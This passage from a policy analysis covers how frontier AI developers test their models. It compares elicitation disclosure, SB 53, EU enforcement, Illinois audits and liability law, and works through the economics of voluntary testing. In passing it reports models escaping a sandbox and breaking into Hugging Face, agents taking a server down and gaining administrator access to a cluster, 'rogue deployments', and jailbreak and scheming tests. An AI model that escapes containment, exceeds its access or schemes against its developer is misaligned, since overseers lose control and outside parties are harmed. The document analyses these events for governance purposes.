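- Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 tools, extra reasoning time and repeated attempts, and rewrote prompts after studying its failures. Some of its weapons tests used a version of the model trained not to refuse.
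- Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 10 to 50 attempts at hacking tasks. In tests of AI research, it allowed either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in total each way.
- OpenAI gave GPT-5 12 attempts at hacking challenges. It also used specially trained versions "where relevant", but did not specify in which tests.

The entry for the other five developers is "Not Mentioned". A reader cannot interpret a score without this information, because the same model can look weak or strong depending on how many attempts it had.

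The five developers did not necessarily break any rule. The code requires developers to describe their elicitation to the AI Office, not to the public. xAI had signed the code, and Meta had refused to. DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok-4 came out before the EU duties began in August 2025.

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using material gathered up to 3 June 2026. The risk-assessment grade covers tests for dangerous capabilities, elicitation, human uplift studies, external testing and review, and rewards for reporting flaws.

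| Developer | Model examined in November 2025 | Elicitation methods reported | Risk-assessment grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Yes, but not always for which tests | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | C+ |
| Meta | Llama 4 | No | D+ |
| xAI | Grok-4 | No | D− |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | No | F |
| DeepSeek | R1 | No | F |
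| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | No | F |
| Mistral | Not included | Not included | F |

OpenAI ranked first among the companies graded C+ because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. But the index, published in the same month as the break-in at Hugging Face, recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely. The index also praises Anthropic's elicitation in tests of whether models can do AI research or scheme against their developer.

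The criticism of xAI comes closest to describing a breach. According to the index, xAI's evaluations have "gaping holes", such as a lack of data on whether its models can do AI research, and the company has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to the decision to release. The EU code requires signatories to make that connection, so if xAI has no such procedure, it is hard to see how it could meet the code. However, the experts relied mainly on public documents, and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so it may have told the AI Office more than it told the public.

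The same doubt applies to every grade in the index. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has difficulty telling poor testing from poor disclosure. The experts also chose their own weights for each item. A C+ is therefore a rough judgement of what a company has shown, and a company that tested well but published nothing would get a low grade.

It is also hard to tell how independent the outside testers were. SB 53 requires developers to disclose in their transparency reports how far outsiders took part, but a developer could satisfy this by naming a firm that gets most of its income from that developer. The institute therefore asked companies about such financial and commercial ties in its 2026 survey.

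### Why one set of results is not enough

Suppose two models each help with 2 out of 100 dangerous requests in a test of the finished product. With the safeguards switched off, the first model can give useful help with 4 and the second with 80. If a company published only the results for the finished product, the two models would look equally safe. The difference would appear once somebody found a working jailbreak, trained the refusals away or stole the weights.

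Results without safeguards can mislead too. A score of 80 shows that the model is dangerous in the wrong hands, but not whether the company's filters keep it out of them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, work through the four possible combinations:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What a regulator can conclude |
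|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Model refuses | Probably safe to release, even with public weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Model tries to help | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model |
| Dangerous ability found | Model refuses | May be safe as an online service with restrictions, but not with public weights |
| Dangerous ability found | Model helps | Not safe to release until the safeguards improve |

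The second row shows why a developer should test safeguards even on a harmless model. If the refusals are unreliable now, the developer has time to fix them before it builds a model that needs them.

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed company practice in early 2025, OpenAI had published test results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic had published only results from a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 models. Meta said it ran some hacking tests "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests, so the scores may have understated the models' abilities. All these models are long out of date. The EU code has since required developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards, but SB 53 does not specifically require either result.

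### The first alleged breach of SB 53

Developers can meet SB 53's reporting duty with the system cards they already publish alongside new models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). But California can now fine a developer for departing from its own framework. An early dispute over whether a developer had done so concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect.

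OpenAI classified the model as its first to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

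OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. OpenAI describes other safeguards in that report, such as letting users choose which websites the agent may visit.

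OpenAI said it had no definitive test for whether the model had long-range autonomy. It relied instead on proxies, which are tests of something related that is easier to measure, and on the judgement of its own experts. It concluded from these that the model lacked the ability. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, found the framework unambiguous.

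If the Midas Project reads the framework correctly, OpenAI failed to comply, regardless of how autonomous the model was. If OpenAI reads it correctly, there was no breach, but the requirement looks weak, because OpenAI wrote the rule, chose the tests that decided whether the rule applied, and had its own staff confirm the result. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

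*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* noted in December 2025 that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework. California's attorney general could settle the point by bringing a case, but the office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### Does SB 53 work by producing evidence?

A law with such loose requirements may still be useful if it tells governments things they would not otherwise know, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The paper argues that AI changes so fast that detailed rules written now may lock in ineffective methods, but that waiting for better knowledge leaves the public exposed.

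SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can base later rules on what everyone has learned. On this view, even a badly designed test has some value if the company has to describe the test and its result, because experts can point out its flaws and legislators can see which standards are missing. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

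The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives this argument some support. Within about a week of the release, outsiders compared OpenAI's report with its framework and found an apparent mismatch. The major developers were already publishing such documents before SB 53, so outsiders might have noticed the mismatch without the law, but there would have been no fine for breaking a promise.

The public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face, probably the most informative AI safety event of the year, from the two companies involved, not through SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not require OpenAI to tell the state. That is a failure of SB 53's reporting requirement, because OpenAI could comply fully and report nothing.

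KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed escapes by their models, and that other developers may have had escapes they did not disclose. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that Meta's models had also been involved in a hacking incident by late August. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, said in August that the law should go further. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

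Ziosi and colleagues accept much of this. They call SB 53 a first step and write that California needs stronger capacity for evaluation and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of those involved have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One co-author now works at Anthropic, another at the California office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI.

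Verification is the weaker part of the "trust but verify" approach in California's SB 53. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that the law provides "disclosure of intent", while good governance would need verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that, without outside verification, the state would enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes a warning from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which first set out the "trust but verify" approach, that "transparency alone is insufficient".

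### What an Illinois audit will check

From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year. METR describes this as a procedural audit. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed a framework, and whether it published the required reports on its models, including summaries of its risk assessments. The auditor does not have to judge whether the models are safe or whether the tests are good.

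The auditor must be competent in frontier AI safety and have no financial interest in the developer. The auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must supply all the material the auditor reasonably needs, but can insist that the auditor read it on the premises or make no copies. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, recommend corrections and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials also receive the redacted copy and can request the full report.

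A hypothetical company promises in its framework to test the finished product with 200 multiple-choice questions about making pathogens, and to treat a score of 60 per cent or more as dangerous. The model refuses to answer 150 questions and gets 40 of the other 50 right. The company records a score of 40 out of 200, or 20 per cent, and releases the model.

This company should pass its audit because it published a framework, ran the promised test, applied the promised threshold and reported the result. But the model was right on 80 per cent of the questions it answered. If those questions were typical, anyone who bypassed its refusals would have a model that scores well above the company's own danger threshold.

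If the company had also promised a human uplift study and skipped it to meet a launch date, the auditor would have to report a material deviation. Companies that expect such audits therefore have a reason to promise less.

Auditors who can read internal records will still be able to catch problems that nobody outside the company can catch today, such as a test the company claims to have run but never did, or a threshold it changed after seeing the score. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have access to the records behind the company's decision and would have to judge whether it had kept to its framework. The main weakness is that developers choose and pay their auditors, as New York City employers do for their bias audits, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

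### The EU's first questions to developers

The EU's AI Office can examine the tests themselves. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The firm had found the office very cooperative until then.

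Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, described the questions to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

- how developers stop people, or AI systems, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

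More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the developers that got the safety questions, and said the Commission had left some out because it was already in close contact with them. Her description covers the conditions of testing more than the tests themselves. For example, an answer about access might show that an outside evaluator had three days with a model, but not whether the developer's own hacking test was too easy.

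If a company ignores such a request, the Commission has to send another, and can fine the company only if that also goes unanswered, Euractiv reports.

The Commission then took a harder tone, with its spokesman Thomas Regnier saying on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He also mentioned the power to recall models, which the Commission had not publicly raised before in connection with particular incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

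In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins, including how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected organisations in the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

People interviewed by Bloomberg said formal investigations could begin in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

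An investigation would have to address the AI Act's exemption for research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that it was unclear whether the Act covered models that escape from a test environment. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption is a stronger defence for OpenAI's unreleased prototype than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have failed to comply if the exemption does not cover Sol, but if it covers both models, the requirement itself is at fault.

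### Can 36 people check the tests?

The unit that evaluates models for the AI Office had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan. Fortune (2026) reported three days later that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It is unclear from the two reports whether these figures overlap.

A team of this size can read a lot of reports but can't repeat many of the tests in them. Suppose that fully repeating one developer's assessment of a model took five specialists for each of the four risks that the EU code always covers, and lasted the code's suggested 20 business days. That one model would occupy 20 of the 36 staff for a month. The office can hire outside experts and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, but it will have to accept most results as the developers report them.

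Uuk summarises an open letter from three European campaign groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

### What nobody outside can find out

Most people who can see the detailed evidence are forbidden or unwilling to publish it. In the EU, the AI Office sees far more than the public does, so outsiders cannot check whether xAI described its elicitation to the office, or whether the developers that received a C+ do better testing than their published documents suggest.

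According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), California's public-records law does not cover incident reports or summaries of risk from internal use, so the state can refuse a journalist who asks for them. From January 2027, the state will publish annual summaries of incidents without company names. Readers will not be able to tell whether the incidents happened at one company or several, or whether a test before release should have revealed the danger.

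Developers can also redact trade secrets and sensitive information from the reports they do publish, as the law firm Steptoe points out. Some redactions are justified, since a full account of how a model answered questions about pathogens could help someone make one. But readers can't tell whether a redacted passage contains dangerous information or shows that a test had only ten questions.

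## Should developers test more than the law requires?

Developers have good reasons to test more than the law requires, especially when only their own staff use a model. The law requires the least testing of these models, and outsiders can rarely examine them. Passing the required tests is also a weak defence in court, both in the United States and under the EU's new liability rules. But extra tests take time and scarce experts, and a company that finds a flaw may have to disclose it. Since 2025, companies have run or allowed several revealing tests that no law specified, mostly on models they had already released.

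Legally required tests of ordinary products also don't cover many risks. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point out that American bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and need not test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but need not check whether the smoke is toxic. A bicycle maker with many customers over 200 pounds would be unwise to run only the required brake test.

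### What developers know and what they stand to lose

A developer can test a model during training, read its full reasoning and switch off its refusals, which equally skilled outsiders can rarely do. When OpenAI (2025) tested two of Anthropic's models, it used the public interface, with some safeguards relaxed, and warned that differences in access and familiarity made it hard to compare them fairly with its own models.

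Being the first to see a danger helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the hacking tests continued.

Developers also suffer some of the damage when a model they use internally misbehaves. OpenAI's agents, for example, brought down one of the company's servers and gained administrator access to a research cluster. But outsiders suffer too, and a company that bears only part of the harm may skip a test that is worth running.

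Suppose a test costs 2 (in millions of dollars, say) and has a 20 per cent chance of finding a flaw. The flaw costs 5 to fix and does 30 of harm if left alone. The average gain from testing is:

0.2 × (30 − 5) − 2 = 3

If the company bears only 40 per cent of the harm, the flaw costs it 12 instead of 30, and its gain from testing is 0.2 × (12 − 5) − 2 = −0.6. It would save money by not testing, although the public would be worse off. With these numbers, the company has to bear more than half of the harm before testing pays. In a catastrophe it might bear far less, so self-interest is a poor reason to expect companies to test for the worst risks. Courts can raise the company's share by making it compensate the people it harms.

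### Is meeting the safety rules a defence?

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow off New Jersey. The trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they had no radio receivers, which could have warned the crews to take shelter. Few tug operators supplied such radios at the time. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) upheld the ruling on appeal. He wrote that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt new devices, and that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* shows that American courts were still quoting this around 2000.

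That case was about common practice, so it suggests only that a developer cannot excuse a missing test by showing that its rivals skipped it too. Compliance with a safety regulation counts for somewhat more. According to Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance*, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that many courts follow, treats compliance as evidence that a design was sound, but not as conclusive proof. *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability* reports that the drafters declined to give compliance more weight. Because courts see such regulations as a minimum, they treat a violation as negligence in itself but compliance only as evidence for the defence.

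Pennsylvania goes further. In December 2023, its Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer in a product liability case may not even tell the jury that its product met government and industry standards. Justice Mundy (2023) wrote the lead opinion. Only a few states take this view.

In a New Mexico case, a company that knew how to make its product safer was sued for not doing so, though no rule required it. Thomas Brooks died in 1988 when his light aircraft, built by Beech in 1968, crashed. It had lap belts but no shoulder harnesses, which no federal rule or industry standard required in such aircraft when it was built. The trial court rejected the design claim for that reason. The state's Supreme Court revived it in *Brooks v. Beech Aircraft Corp* (Ransom, 1995), holding that a claimant can prove a defective design without showing that the manufacturer broke any rule.

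The court did not decide whether Beech was liable. But an expert had testified that Beech had developed a workable harness by 1951 and fitted harnesses as standard in some aircraft before 1968. A developer that invents a safeguard or a better test and then does not use it on a product could face similar evidence.

The main exception is pre-emption, where a federal law overrides claims under state law. Manufacturers typically raise it in cases about prescription drugs and motor vehicles, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). No federal statute sets tests for frontier models, so AI developers currently have little basis for this defence. None of these cases was about AI, however. An American court might first have to decide whether a chatbot counts as a product, though a negligence claim does not depend on that.

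The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, includes software in its definition of a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so meeting the legal requirements may not be enough to avoid liability.

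| What the developer argues | How the directive treats the argument |
|---|---|
| The product met all safety requirements | One circumstance among many for the court to consider |
| A legal requirement itself caused the defect | Full defence, if the developer proves it |
| We did not know about the defect | No defence in itself |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available | Full defence, if the developer proves it, but member states may restrict or remove it |
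| A hacker also contributed to the harm | Does not reduce the developer's liability |

The most important defence for developers deciding how much to test is that nobody could have discovered the defect. Under the directive, whether a defect was discoverable depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the company knew. Suppose a health chatbot passes every required test but recommends dangerous doses after very long conversations. If researchers had already published a way to test such conversations, the company could not escape liability by arguing that no law required it to use that method.

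The directive also makes it risky to hide results. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The directive covers only some of the harms that frontier laws address. It applies to death, injury and damage to individuals' property and data, but not to damage to a company's servers, so Hugging Face could not have used it to claim for the break-in. Models already on sale stay under the old directive unless their developer substantially modifies them. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

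### What voluntary tests have found

Developers have run some tests that no law specified. OpenAI, for example, simulated a release by having a new model continue old conversations. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results in August.

OpenAI compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. It wanted to see what kinds of misbehaviour the models might attempt, not how often they would misbehave in ordinary use. The results varied with the type of test:

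- **Conflicting instructions.** The Claude models were the best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.
- **Jailbreaks.** The Claude models generally resisted these less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.
- **Factual questions.** The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but stated more falsehoods.
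- **Scheming, or covertly working against instructions.** OpenAI's o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before acting.

Individual transcripts revealed more than the scores. In one, Opus 4 had to guard a password. It recognised the user's request as a trick, reasoned that it must not reveal the password, and then included the password in its reply while explaining how it would respond. A tester who had seen only the failure might have concluded that the model had fallen for the trick. The exercise also exposed mistakes by OpenAI's automatic grader in one jailbreak test. After allowing for them, OpenAI found the Claude models about as robust as o3 on that test.

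Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned. Anthropic's tests also covered subjects that OpenAI described as less conventional, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". But OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses generally matched problems it was already working on.

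The comparison was biased because, for the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations that its red-teamers had designed to defeat OpenAI's own models. Claude may have done well only because its weaknesses were different. Both companies have since replaced these models, but the method would work on new ones.

A different kind of check is to review a developer's reasoning. In a February 2026 risk report covering Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic let METR review the argument and gave it unpublished material (METR, 2026).

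METR found that a survey Anthropic cited about use of the model had too few respondents and overly coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic problem was that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate and that, from the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

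Test questions could not have revealed these faults, because the faults lay in how Anthropic had interpreted its evidence. The procedural audits that Illinois will require could miss them too. METR's review also led to changes, as METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

Such reviews can also help with redactions, which ordinary readers cannot judge. METR (2026) read both the full text and the public version of a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work.

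A third exercise examined models used inside companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR looked at the risk of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without their developer's permission, and expected them to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months. The report examined the kind of internal use that the laws on frontier models barely cover, though it did not predict the break-in at Hugging Face that July.

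### How voluntary tests become requirements

A developer that invents a better test may change what regulators expect. Under the EU code's "state-of-the-art" standard, a newly published method can become something the code requires. SB 53 likewise made developers' voluntary frameworks mandatory.

Outside review of risk reports may be at an early stage of the same process. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties that might later arise under Anthropic's own safety policy, and published it alongside a review by METR. By 2026, METR was recommending regular outside assessment of internal AI use across the industry.

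Companies can also oppose a requirement on the grounds that it is not yet common practice. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected to a proposal to give outside evaluators free access to models because it went far beyond "still-evolving norms", under which companies gave access to selected assessors on strict conditions. That objection would have been harder to make if more companies had already given free access.

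A developer's testing method may become the legal rule, which gives the developer reasons both to test more and to keep quiet about its tests. If the method becomes the rule, the developer has already paid to develop it and its rivals have not. The developer may also have helped to choose a test on which its own models do well. But once it has published a demanding test, regulators may expect it to run the test on every new model, even when its staff are busy or the result is likely to be bad.

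### The costs of looking harder

Extra tests cost money and take up experts' time. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. It adds that the opportunity cost, or what the firm could have earned by using those resources elsewhere, may be much larger over time. Voluntary tests have an opportunity cost too. If a model leads the market for four months before a rival overtakes it, an extra month of testing could use up a quarter of that lead.

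Specialists are harder to find than money. The industry paper on the second draft of the EU code warned that six-monthly reports "will divert AI safety engineering and research resources" into redundant documents. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, from the same register, said there were few expert outside assessors and the science of evaluation was still immature. It argued that outside testing should be optional, and encouraged mainly when the model posed additional risks and the developer lacked the expertise to assess them but could find a qualified assessor.

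These papers come from companies that would have to do the work. Their arguments are against compulsory work, and might support leaving staff free to run tests that a company considers more useful. The final code met some of the objections by exempting unchanged and "similarly safe" models. One request, in the paper on the third draft, was that developers report only confirmed serious incidents and not near misses. That now looks like a mistake, because at OpenAI the near misses of May and June 2026 were the best warning of what happened in July.

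Testing can also create dangers. A detailed report on how a model helped someone plan how to produce a virus could help the next person who tries. Removing a model's refusals for a test creates a more dangerous version, which someone could steal. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a hacking test. A developer that wants to test more therefore has to spend some of its effort containing the tests.

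### Why a company might prefer not to know

A company that looks for flaws may later have to tell others what it found. Polinsky and Shavell built a mathematical model of how this affects the decision to look.

In the model, each company sells a product that may harm its buyers. The company doesn't know how harmful the product is but can pay to test it. If disclosure is voluntary, the company announces good results and withholds bad ones. Buyers are suspicious of a company that says nothing, but they cannot tell whether it found a problem or never tested. If disclosure is mandatory, a company that tests must reveal any result, so buyers can infer that a silent company did not test.

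Suppose a product is equally likely to be harmless or to cause each buyer an average harm of 4. It costs nothing to make. The first buyer would pay 10 for a harmless one, and the price must fall by 1 for each further unit sold. A company that sets the most profitable price earns (10 − *h*)²/4, where *h* is the harm that buyers expect. If half the companies test and disclosure is voluntary, two-thirds of the silent companies never tested, and the other third found a problem. Buyers therefore expect harm of about 2.7 from a silent company.

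| Company's profit | Voluntary disclosure | Mandatory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, product harmless | 25 | 25 |
| Tested, product harmful | 13.4 (keeps quiet) | 9 |
| Did not test | 13.4 | 16 |
| Average gain from testing, before its cost | 5.8 | 1 |

Mandatory disclosure makes testing less attractive in two ways. Companies can no longer conceal bad results by passing as untested, and buyers no longer suspect untested companies of hiding bad results. In this example, a test that costs 3 would be worth running if disclosure were voluntary but not if it were mandatory.

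Neither mandatory nor voluntary disclosure is always better for the public. Mandatory disclosure tells buyers everything companies know, while voluntary disclosure leads companies to find out more, and buyers hear about some of the good results. Under mandatory disclosure, companies will usually test too little because buyers get part of the benefit of testing. With demand like that in the example, the company receives exactly half of that benefit.

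Disclosure can reverse a company's decision about whether to run the earlier test, which costs 2 and has a 20 per cent chance of finding a flaw. Suppose the company bears all 30 of the harm, but has to announce any flaw it finds and loses 20 in sales as a result, even after fixing it.

| What the company does | Its average cost |
|---|---|
| Does not test | 0.2 × 30 = 6 |
| Tests and fixes any flaw without disclosing it | 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 |
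| Tests, fixes any flaw and discloses it | 2 + 0.2 × (5 + 20) = 7 |

Testing gains the company 3 without disclosure but loses it 1 with disclosure. If results are disclosed, the company therefore does not test, and any flaw stays in the product. Testing would still pay if disclosing a flaw reduced sales by less than 15, or if a clean result, which the company can expect four times in five, raised sales by more than 1.25.

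In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, the buyers are the people at risk, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. Customers who want help with spreadsheets may not care that the model can also provide dangerous information about viruses. A bad test result may therefore hurt the developer mostly through regulators, lawsuits and the press. A bad result reported only to the AI Office should also reduce sales less than one announced publicly.

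If the law requires the test itself, the company cannot choose not to know the result. Polinsky and Shavell note that governments should always require disclosure if they could perfectly control what companies find out. They doubt that regulators know enough to exercise such control, and cite the bicycle and mattress tests as examples of its limits.

State laws on frontier models add another reason for caution, because they require developers to run the tests they promise in their own frameworks. A cautious company might therefore run extra tests but leave them out of its framework, so that it can drop them later without breaking the law.

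### Would a safe harbour help?

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequence if the company meets certain conditions. SB 53 has a narrow one, for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Broader protection could encourage companies to look for flaws, depending on what it covers.

The same test can illustrate two possible safe harbours, assuming the company would have to pay the 30 of harm in damages. One keeps a result confidential if the company fixes the flaw. The other frees any company that ran the test from paying damages and lets it keep the result to itself.

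| Rule | Cheapest choice for the company | Its average cost | Does the flaw remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, no safe harbour | Do not test | 6 | Yes |
| Confidential result if the company fixes the flaw | Test and fix | 3 | No |
| No damages for companies that test | Test and leave the flaw | 2 | Yes |

Immunity from damages gives the company a reason to test but removes its reason to fix the flaws it finds. People are still exposed to the flaw, and they can no longer claim compensation for the harm it causes. Confidentiality works better in this example because the company still has to pay damages if it leaves the flaw in place.

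Confidentiality also has drawbacks. Someone injured by an earlier version of the product may need the test results as evidence, and a company could try to protect embarrassing documents by labelling them as safety tests. A regulator could reduce both problems by protecting only results that the company reports promptly, and by letting courts order their release to people with a plausible claim. These limits would weaken the protection, but the company still wouldn't have to announce the results publicly.

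EU countries have little room to offer safe harbours from product liability. The new directive prohibits national rules that limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, and it requires countries to let courts order the release of evidence. Regulators could still be lenient over fines for companies that report what they find.

The directive may also make such protection less necessary. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, if companies must compensate buyers for all harm regardless of fault, buyers have no reason to avoid a risky product. Bad test results then do not reduce sales, so mandatory disclosure does not discourage testing. But real compensation is never that complete, and a company that caused a catastrophe might be unable to pay.

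O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over much compliance work, including running evaluations and writing reports. They make the more modest proposal that proper use of such a system could count as evidence that a company complied. That would reward careful procedures without granting immunity. But if the system ran only a standard set of tests, companies might see little reason to go further, and could shift effort away from risks the set did not cover.

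### Does voluntary testing survive competition?

Competition can stop companies from running a test even if all of them would benefit from it. Suppose two companies would each gain 3 from the test, as in the first example, but a company that tests alone releases its model later and loses 4 in sales to its rival. The table shows one company's gain.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
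| Company tests | 3 | −1 |
| Company skips the test | 4 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains 1 more by skipping the test. The rival faces the same choice, so neither tests and both gain nothing. If both had tested, each would have gained 3. A law requiring both to test would therefore leave them better off.

Developers have less reason to avoid extra testing if it doesn't delay a release. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models after release, and METR published its reviews of the reports on Opus 4.6 when that model was already in use. METR's review of internal AI use did not depend on a release date either. These exercises show that rivals will cooperate on testing when it takes them little time, but they don't show that rivals would hold back a finished model to test it.

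Even this kind of testing depends on companies' goodwill. Four developers took part in METR's review of internal use, and METR tentatively plans to repeat it in late 2026, but no law requires them to take part again. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the power to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so, and advises it to request one next time. The trust may have had reasons other than competition for not requesting a review.

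Automation could make voluntary tests easier to sustain. In the example, if AI systems shortened the test enough to cut lost sales from 4 to below 3, each company would gain by testing, regardless of what its rival did. But the easiest tests to automate are probably standard ones with clear scores. It may take longer to automate work like METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey, which required someone to notice what the argument had left out.

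Rivals could also try to bind themselves by writing the same extra test into their safety frameworks. California could then fine any large developer that skipped it. But the fine may be far less than the sales lost by waiting to finish the test, and a company can withdraw the promise by changing its framework.

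## How could the law ask for better tests?

The law could get better tests by giving outsiders more control over the testing and by making developers defend the conclusions they draw from it. Several American bills would do one or both. None had become law by early December 2026, and a federal bill could override the state ones.

| Proposal | What it would add | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
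| California AB 1 | Evaluators inside large developers, assigned by the state | Introduced on 7 December |
| California SB 27 | State limits on the computing power that developers use for AI research | Introduced on 7 December |
| Massachusetts Senate provision | An independent evaluation at least every 120 days | Passed by the Senate in July, but missing from the House version |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A federal testing requirement | Introduced in the US House on 23 July |
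| Great American AI Act | A federal testing requirement and a three-year override of state laws on model development | Discussion draft of 4 June, not introduced |
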